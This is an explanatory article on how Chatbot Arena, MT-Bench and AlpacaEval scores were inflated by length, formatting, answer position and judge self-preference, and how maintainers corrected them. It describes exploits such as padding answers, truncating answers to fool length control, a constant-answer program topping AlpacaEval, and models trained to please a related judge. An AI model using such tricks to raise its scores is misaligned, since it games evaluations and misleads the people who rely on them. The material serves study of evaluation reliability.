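# How chat and preference benchmarks were gamed and corrected, 2023 to 2026

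## How chat benchmarks turn preferences into scores

Chat benchmarks rank language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how well they answer open-ended requests. In the most widely used ones since 2023, two models answer the same request, and a person or another language model picks the better answer. A test that scores models this way is called a preference benchmark, and a model that picks the better answer is called a judge. Developers quote the rankings when they release a model, and researchers have read them as a measure of alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour fits what people want. Each of the popular rankings turned out to reward length, formatting or flattery as well as good answers, and its maintainers then changed the data, the judge, the formula or the rules.

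Comparing answers made it possible to score responses to requests that have no answer key. Earlier benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, come with a key, so a program can mark them. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no key, because countless different posts would do. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) judged it extremely hard to mark such answers by fixed rules. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they also fail where none exists.

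Users noticed at once a difference between models that exams did not measure. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a model trained only to continue text, with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot they had made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Both models correctly answered an exam question about how the money supply changes when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds (it grows), so that question alone did not separate them. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

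### From a vote to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a free public website, opened in late April 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues announced it a week later in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), with 4,700 votes on nine models. LMSYS, the group behind it, began as a collaboration of researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the project's own site in September 2024, and the project then took the name LMArena. It became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million in May, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. In January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena and counted more than 5 million monthly users.

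A visitor writes their own request, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for A, B, a tie, or both bad. The platform reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the maintainers discard conversations that name a model or its maker, since those votes are no longer blind. The maintainers also pair models of similar strength more often, because extra votes help most there, and later reweight the votes to correct for the uneven pairing.

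Arena visitors compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, it would be impossible to hold so many strangers to one marking scheme. Later evidence supports that choice: people became harder to satisfy but still chose between two given answers in much the same way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet during 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

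To get from votes to a ranking, the maintainers assume that every model has a single strength and that the gap between two strengths fixes the odds of a vote. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If ξ(m) is the strength of model m, then

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(n) − ξ(m)))

A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to every model's strength doesn't change the probabilities. A site full of poor models could therefore show the same scores as a site full of excellent ones.

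The leaderboard prints these strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where one unit of ξ comes to about 174 points. With R for a model's Arena score, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

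At first the site also used Elo's chess procedure, which updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains points in proportion to how surprising the win was, and recent games count more than old ones. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it makes the ratings of fixed models depend on the order in which votes arrive. In December 2023, LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* announced a change to the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores the order of votes and gave steadier ratings with smaller margins of error. To account for those margins, the site displays a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above its own.

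The same post shows how much small gaps in score matter. GPT-4-Turbo scored 1217 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 1112, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 65% of their meetings. Only 49 points separated the third and fourteenth of the sixteen models in the table. A model would gain about that much from a stylistic habit that won it 57% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. The formula doesn't account for why people vote as they do, so anything that consistently sways voters affects the score.

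### The same comparison with a judge

Human votes are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test twenty versions of a model in a week. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from Stanford, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, did the same number for $13.60 in 24 minutes. LMSYS had already used GPT-4 as a judge in March 2023 to advertise its own chatbot. *Vicuna* (2023) called the result "fun and non-scientific". Three months later, Zheng and colleagues studied the method properly and published MT-Bench.

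MT-Bench consists of 80 questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In a pairwise comparison, GPT-4 receives the question and both answers in one prompt, which tells it to judge their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail impartially, and to ignore their order and length. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and ends with a code for answer A, answer B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade single answers from 1 to 10, and the published MT-Bench score is the average of those grades over 160 turns. From June 2023, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard listed this score beside the Arena rating and the MMLU result (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023).

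AlpacaEval keeps to comparisons, but every model meets the same opponent. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction the software puts the two answers in random order and asks the judge which is better. The average over all instructions is the win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write as

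win rate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

Here x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the model and the baseline, f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m, and E_x is the average over instructions. The win rate ranges from 0% to 100%. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline changes a win rate of 30% to 70%.

A win rate can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline model. On AlpacaEval's first leaderboard, GPT-4 won 95.3% of the time against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. After the maintainers replaced the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo and changed the judge, the GPT-4 entry had a win rate of 23.6%.

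### How far judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared them with GPT-4's verdicts. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the source of the often-quoted claim that LLM judges agree with humans over 80% of the time, as often as humans agree with each other.

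The figure leaves out ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. With those included, GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time and people agree with each other 63% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. The comparison with human agreement also makes the judge look somewhat better than it is, according to the paper's own appendix. If two people vote A and one votes B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A fairer ceiling is how often a person agrees with the majority of voters, which was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 came close to that ceiling when ties and inconsistent verdicts were left out, but was 15 points below it when they were included.

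Agreement also depended on the gap between the two models. It approached 100% when one was far stronger and dropped to about 70% when they were close. Leaderboard readers mostly care about comparing close models, and the headline number is least reliable for those comparisons.

The same paper listed ways in which judges went wrong.

Position bias was the clearest bias. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to each judge model in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24%. All three tended to favour the answer shown first. The bias was strongest on open questions. GPT-4 was consistent on only 42% of the writing questions, compared with 86% of the mathematics and coding questions.

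"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested model judges for verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers. GPT-4 reworded the list items in 23 answers that contained a numbered list, and the reworded items were placed before the originals. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer as better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

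The evidence that judges preferred their own answers was weaker. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and some judges also favoured other models. Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that the bias was real, because it was hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

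Judge models also made mistakes when grading arithmetic they could do themselves. GPT-4 calculated a bookshop bill correctly when asked alone, but accepted a wrong total when it appeared in one of the answers being judged. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. The solution serves as an answer key, so this method helps only with questions that can have one.

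### Swapping the answers

The first general correction was for position bias. Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise, they recorded a tie. AlpacaEval runs each comparison once, in random order, and relies on the errors to cancel out over many questions.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers did not work. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions, using a prompt that included this instruction. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, so a careless or dishonest tester could have reported either number.

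Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect of position, but not of other features. Suppose a judge's preference for an answer is Q + P + L, where Q is the answer's quality, P the effect of its place in the prompt and L the effect of its length. When the answers trade places, P changes sign while Q and L stay the same, so the average is Q + L. The effects of formatting, a confident tone and resemblance to the judge's own prose remain in the average in the same way. Maintainers later had to correct for such features separately, with length control on AlpacaEval and style control on Chatbot Arena.

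Treating both models evenly does not make a judge good at identifying the better answer. If a judge changes its verdict on three pairs out of four when the answers are swapped, testing both orders turns those pairs into ties, which is fair to both models but doesn't show which is better. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three human annotators. GPT-4 reached 60.9% with six verdicts per question in a random order and 62.5% with three in each order, a gain of about one question in 80. The average annotator reached 71.7%.

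Newer judges seem to need the correction less. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the judge always picks the first answer. On the same scale, four of the five favoured an answer with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose by 0.40 to 0.76. The position result deserves some caution because Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, and the judges of 2023 already called such pairs a tie every time. They failed on pairs that were similar but not identical, which are the kind a leaderboard of closely matched models produces.

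### Three things called gaming

People who write about these benchmarks use "gaming" to mean any rise in a score without a matching rise in quality. The term covers quite different events, and the differences affect who is to blame and how to fix the problem.

Developers sometimes tune for the score on purpose. A team that knows a judge prefers long answers, for example, may submit the wordiest of several versions. Dubois and colleagues describe how AlpacaEval became open to this. Its makers built it for their own development work and did not correct for length or style, partly because human annotators showed similar preferences. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit those preferences to a degree that was not apparent in the original data. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

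A model can also learn a bias in training without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues nearly showed this with their own model. They trained a small version of Vicuna on 3,000 conversations, chosen because they contained several turns written by GPT-4, and had GPT-4 grade the result on MT-Bench. The score rose from 2.74 for the raw model to 5.95. Training on a set 77 times larger raised it only to 6.00. On MMLU, the small set moved the model from 35.2 to 37.3 and the large set to 47.1. Part of the rise on MT-Bench was surely real, since the raw model could barely hold a conversation. But the small set had taught the model nearly everything the judge rewarded and little of what MMLU tested. A developer who looked only at the judge's grade would have missed this without breaking any rule.

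The padded lists are another kind of case, in which a researcher builds an attack to show that it works. Such an attack proves that a score can rise without an improvement in quality, but not that any model on the leaderboard got its place that way. The two are often confused in headlines about a "broken" benchmark. Submission rules can restrain deliberate tuning, but not a bias that models acquire in training without anyone intending it. To correct that bias, the maintainers have to change the measure.

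### Preference as a measure of alignment

Zheng and colleagues presented MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as tests of a model's alignment with human preference, which they said exams neglected. By this definition, a model is better aligned if people, or a judge that imitates people, choose its answers more often. The definition is narrow but reasonable, because training chatbots on human preferences had made them far more pleasant to use, and exam scores barely reflected the change.

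Preference scores leave out a lot, as the benchmarks' creators acknowledged early on. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. Chiang and colleagues also acknowledged neglecting safety, and expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose requests may not resemble those of a hospital or a law firm. AlpacaEval's documentation warns against using it to decide whether to release a model, partly because the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause.

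Arena votes are an imperfect measure of factual accuracy. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of votes with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its battles against the much weaker Llama-2-13B among ordinary voters, but 87% and 89% with the two checkers. On the Arena scale, its lead was roughly 75 to 115 points smaller with ordinary voters than with the checkers.

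Voters also judge an answer when they read it, before they have followed its medical advice or run its code for a month, and they may like it because it agrees with them. The score therefore measures what pleased voters at the time. This is often also what helped them, but a developer who trains a model to raise the score can't tell from the score when it isn't.

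## AlpacaEval and the reward for long answers

Length was one of the things that raised an answer's rating from AlpacaEval's judge. Its makers designed the benchmark for their work on Alpaca, a small chatbot, and AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators. They took its 805 instructions from five existing test sets. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic and 80 from Vicuna.

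Most of the instructions are simple, such as "How did US states get their names?" AlpacaEval's documentation includes a sample verdict on that question from a version of the judge that explains its choices. The judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the older GPT-4's because it had more detail, bold headings and a wider range of examples. It found the older model's answer accurate but less comprehensive.

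The makers published their results as a leaderboard and let anyone add a model. To add one, a developer generated the 805 answers, ran the judge and submitted the files through GitHub. By March 2024 the leaderboard had more than 120 entries.

### Why the makers left length alone

On AlpacaEval's early leaderboard page, its makers listed the length of each model's answers beside its win rate and warned that GPT-4 and Claude, as judges, might favour longer answers. People seemed to favour them too. The makers had collected votes from 16 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and when one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the workers chose the longer one 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time.

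A rule that always picks the longest answer agreed with the majority of the workers 62.2% of the time. A single worker agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, only 3.5 points more, and GPT-4 reached 69.2%. The makers had chosen agreement with people as their standard, which gave them little reason to remove the preference for length.

With the prompt that LMSYS used, a GPT-4 judge chose the longer answer with probability 0.74. The AlpacaEval team reworded its own prompt to lower this to 0.68, and advised against using judges above 0.7. The team also suspected that the rate at which human annotators chose longer answers came more from how it had collected the votes than from a true human bias.

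The human figure was a weak justification for the judge's. According to their documentation, the makers used each judge to rank nine models and compared the result with a ranking from human votes. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one, and the longest-answer rule's had a correlation of 0.27. The makers note that nine models are too few for precise figures. Still, length predicted which of two answers a worker would choose far better than it predicted which model people would rank higher.

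### What a request for detail was worth

Dubois and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain from the judge's bias toward long answers. They gave six models the same instructions in three versions. One was unchanged, one added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and one asked the model to be concise while still including all the necessary information.

GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its plain answers scored 50% by definition. It won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. If these were Arena votes, the difference would be about 310 rating points, three times the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on Chatbot Arena in December 2023. Weaker models also gained from the request for detail. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4%, passing GPT-4's plain answers at 23.6%.

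The March 2024 leaderboard was consistent with a reward for long answers. The three entries just behind the baseline were open models whose answers averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and ranked 29th.

This does not show that the developers of the long-winded models set out to exploit the judge, because training on preferences tends to lengthen answers by itself. Hu and colleagues found that the average answer from the largest version of Tülu 2, an open model, grew from 184 to 267 words after such training. Dubois and colleagues say only that the results fit the hypothesis that open models had exploited the length bias.

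### Taking length out of the win rate

On 12 March 2024 the maintainers made a corrected score the default. It estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody rewrites the answers. Dubois and colleagues fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts from three things, then remove the part that depends on length:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

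Here logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline. With this term alone, the formula would be the Bradley-Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses.

The length term uses d, the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing d by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts it on a common scale, where 1 is a fairly large gap for this pair of models. The tanh function then limits the result to between −1 and 1. It gives 0.76 for one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length.

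The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some requests than others. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects this model's results. Including the term makes the estimates more precise because it leaves less variation unexplained.

For example, a model somewhat weaker than the baseline might have a model term of −0.4. If φ_m is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, then the length term is 0.76 and the sum is 0.36. The formula predicts that the judge will prefer the model's answer 59% of the time. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the prediction is 40%, so the extra length turns a likely loss into a likely win. Doubling the difference in length would raise the 59% only to 64%.

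The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected predictions over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

The result still has the properties of a win rate, because every term is zero when a model is compared with itself and changes sign when the model and the baseline are swapped.

The maintainers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all models together. They then hold those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change the other models' scores. For 128 models, they estimate the formula's 1,189 coefficients from about 103,000 leaderboard verdicts.

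*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, points out that length control adjusts the overall win rate but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. Those verdicts still reflect the judge's full preference for length, which affects anyone who reads them individually or trains a model on them.

### What the correction achieved

GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same three prompts. The table shows how much the scores of five of the six models changed between the concise and detailed prompts.

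| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Change in points | Length-controlled (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |

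GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral are the most favourable cases for the length correction. Dubois and colleagues report that the typical variation across the three prompts fell from about a quarter of a model's score to a tenth. Part of that fall occurred because the correction raised the scores of most models, which write less than the baseline, so the same variation became a smaller share of the score. In percentage points, the June version of GPT-4 varied nearly as much as before, and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied slightly more. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its score from 25.3% to 30.3%, about the same as the June GPT-4 scored without such a request (30.2%).

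*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar remaining length effect in a small Llama 3 model trained to write to a requested length. As the requested length varied, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, so a developer could still gain six percentage points by finding the right length.

On the leaderboard, the correction reversed the order of the long and short entries.

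| Entry | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 | up 8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Snorkel's tuned Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual AI's tuned Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |
| Yi-34B-Chat with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | down 8 |

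The three entries that fell had ranked second, third and fourth. All three used PairRM, a small model that predicts which answer people would prefer. "Best of 16" means the system wrote sixteen answers to each instruction and submitted the one that scored highest. These entries lost only two to five points, and they fell in rank mostly because models that gave shorter answers rose past them.

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the new ranking was better by comparing it with Chatbot Arena's. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.07). A high correlation is also fairly easy to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, and it is little evidence that close rivals are in the right order.

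The direction of the change still suggests that Arena's voters rewarded length less than GPT-4 did. Arena did not yet correct its scores for length in March 2024 (its style control came later), so they included any preference its voters had for longer answers. If that preference had been as strong as GPT-4's, correcting AlpacaEval for length should have made the two rankings less alike.

### Cutting answers short on purpose

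The correction created a new way to cheat, which Dubois and colleagues found and tested. The formula estimates the effect of length from a model's own 805 answers by checking whether the model loses more often where it wrote less, a pattern that a developer can fake.

In one test of AlpacaEval's length correction, GPT-4 answers were cut to a few characters unless they clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The judge rejected the shortened answers, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. Because every short answer lost and every answer of normal length won, the formula attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

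The remedy was regularization, a penalty on large values of φ_m. With the penalty, the fit attributes a model's losses first to the model's weakness and only what is left to length. The score of the truncated answers fell to 12.2%, still more than three times their raw win rate, and the scores of honest entries hardly changed. The maintainers kept the raw win rate on the website, where a gap of this kind between the two rates would be easy to see.

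Users had suggested two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, computes a win rate for each group, and averages the two. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that grows with the average difference in length.

| Score | Points gained by truncating answers | Variation across the three prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
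|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Truncation can be used to game the length-balanced rate because it leaves only a few hand-picked winners in the group of longer answers, which counts for half the score. The length-normalized rate resisted truncation best, but the maintainers did not choose it because it did somewhat worse on the other two tests and can no longer be read as a win rate.

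### Do long answers deserve to win?

Hu and colleagues dispute the assumption behind length control, that a fair comparison is between answers of equal length. They argue that whether an answer wins depends on its desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and tone, and on its "information mass", the amount of information it contains. Longer answers usually contain more information, and readers may prefer them for that reason, so a formula that removes the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality.

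Their experiments show that GPT-4 did not reward length alone. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers with broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers written in response to a request for thorough coverage won.

They also asked GPT-4 for answers of fixed lengths and compared each set with the usual baseline, whose answers averaged 364 words.

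| Average length (words) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The raw win rate rises with length up to about 700 words and then drops, so the judge favors longer answers only up to a point. The length-controlled rate stays within an eleven-point range up to 700 words, as it should when one model writes all the answers. At 900 words it falls by 18 points while the raw rate falls by four, which suggests that the length-control formula overcorrects for very long answers.

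The strongest evidence for the objection comes from human judgments. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 professionals and researchers who knew language models well, and five of them judged each answer. The answers came from GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B under three prompts: one for brevity, one for detail, and one for detail, relevance and logic together. In all nine combinations of model and prompt, the judge's raw win rate was closer to the human win rate than the length-controlled rate was. The average gap from the human rate was 3.9 points for the raw rate and 13.6 for the length-controlled rate. The most extreme case was GPT-4's concise answers, which people preferred to the baseline 10.8% of the time. The raw rate was 16.0% and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%.

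Length control is meant to estimate how people would choose between answers of equal length, not between a short answer and a long one, so this comparison is not quite fair to it. Hu and colleagues also ran a better test. They built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark in which the baseline answer falls in the same 200-word band as the model's, and had people judge those pairs too. Against these votes, the average error of the length-controlled rate falls to 8.3 points. Most of that error comes from concise answers, which were still scored far too high.

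The matched pairs also give a rough idea of how much of the benefit of length is real. People preferred GPT-4's answers to the combined prompt 66.7% of the time against the usual baseline and 58.9% of the time against a baseline of similar length. An even match would be 50%, so about half of the advantage remained once length was equal. The length-controlled rate for the same answers was 49.4%, so length control removed the whole advantage.

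Length control therefore seems to treat some useful information as padding. It can still improve a leaderboard, because Hu and colleagues compared different prompts to the same model, while a leaderboard compares different models under their usual prompts. Some of those models had learned to write more regardless of the question. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the question was whether a tweet that called a woman an idiot was offensive, and one answer spent more than 500 words on context and nuance. GPT-4 preferred it to a much shorter answer, but people chose the short one.

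AdapAlpaca also has drawbacks. The maintainers would need a set of baseline answers for every length range, and the baseline model has to lengthen or shorten its answers to fit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can change the quality of those answers.

### How a small model reached 78%

Scores kept rising after the correction. By October 2024, the best entry that the maintainers had checked was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. The best community entry had 78.5%, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The same researchers reached the top of the leaderboard with a program that gives every question the same irrelevant answer. The maintainers verified an entry by generating the answers and running the judge themselves. They had the resources to do this only for models in the top five whose developers contacted them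 and supplied a script that needed no specialized hardware. Community entries were developers' own results, which might be accurate.

The 78.5% entry came from a 9-billion-parameter model. Llama 3 70B, which is many times larger, scored 34.4%. The smaller model's developers combined two techniques.

In June 2024, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* reported that a system in which several open models draft answers and another model combines them scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval, above GPT-4o. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* that the drafts need not come from different models. They sampled four answers from a single tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B and had the same model merge them, which raised its score from 76.7% to 78.5%. On three tests with answer keys, merging in this way added 0.2 to 3.1 points over the best single model,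 so the small gain on AlpacaEval was probably real.

Nearly all of the high score came from the underlying tuned model. To make it, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (*WPO*, 2024) collected five answers from Gemma and one from GPT-4 Turbo for each training prompt. A reward model, trained to score answers as people would, ranked the six. They then trained Gemma to make the best answer more likely and the worst one less likely, giving more weight to answers that Gemma might have written itself.

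The tuned model's win rate was 77.8% before controlling for length and 76.7% after, so length explained little of its score. If Arena voters had agreed with the judge, this 9-billion-parameter model would have scored about 200 points above GPT-4 Turbo and 150 above GPT-4o. Before the tuning, Gemma 2 9B scored 1187 on Chatbot Arena, about the same as the first GPT-4 at 1186, according to Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024). That version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 35.3%.

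Other results from Zhou and colleagues make it hard to treat such scores as a measure of general quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in a similar way, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 9.5% to 43.1%, above Claude 3 Opus at 40.4%. Its MT-Bench grade rose from 6.64 to 7.23. With DPO, a more common training method, adding answers from Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo to data from other sources raised the win rate from 20.6% to 37.9%, while the MT-Bench grade fell slightly, from 7.36 to 7.14. Zhou and colleagues consider that grade too noisy to separate the methods, so the drop may be chance, but MT-Bench showed no gain comparable to the near doubling on AlpacaEval.

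The Mistral experiments also used GPT-4 Turbo in both training and testing. It wrote one of the six candidate answers and graded all of them, and on AlpacaEval it wrote the baseline's answers and judged the comparison. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from related models. The excess preference averaged 19.3% when the data came from a model descended from the judge, 8.9% for another model in the same series and 2.8% for an unrelated one. The maintainers of AlpacaEval had considered this bias and judged it a smaller problem than length, partly because three different judges ranked the same models in the same order. However, they made that check on well-known commercial models, before entries of this kind arrived. The link was weaker for the Gemma model, since a separate reward model did the grading. It is unknown how much of its 76.7% comes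 from leakage and how much from better answers.

A later check suggests that the gains reflected skill at this particular test. *LSC-DPO* (2026), a paper on a new training method, retested a set of preference-trained Llama 3 models from 2024 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, using current judges. Every model scored lower than the one it was trained from, although the same models had improved on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The researchers kept AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as their main tests.

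### AlpacaEval in 2026

The public leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu. The guide calls the leaderboard stale, with no models from 2025 or 2026. The 78.5% entry is still the highest apart from the constant-answer program.

Researchers who develop training methods still use the benchmark, mostly with the length-controlled win rate as the main result. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), published in June, cites the judges' preference for long answers as its reason for doing so. Model developers also use the benchmark. For example, the report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, includes the score.

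Papers that report AlpacaEval scores no longer all use the same judge. The Olmo team replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 to make the verdicts more reliable and cut the cost by about 90%. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the original judge and reports a win rate of 48.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and reports 16.4% for a DPO-trained model of the same size. The two models were trained differently, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap, but the scores are not comparable.

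*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) used GPT-4o as the judge and warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard or in other papers. It adds that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena holds for the original judge and baseline. Anyone who changes either would have to check the score against human votes again.

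## Chatbot Arena and the effect of length, formatting and tone on votes

In August 2024 the Chatbot Arena ranking did not match users' experience of the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, was sixteenth. At the end of the month, *Does style matter?* by LMSYS, the ranking's maintainer, attributed the mismatch to voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers. Adjusting the scores for length and formatting changed the order of the models.

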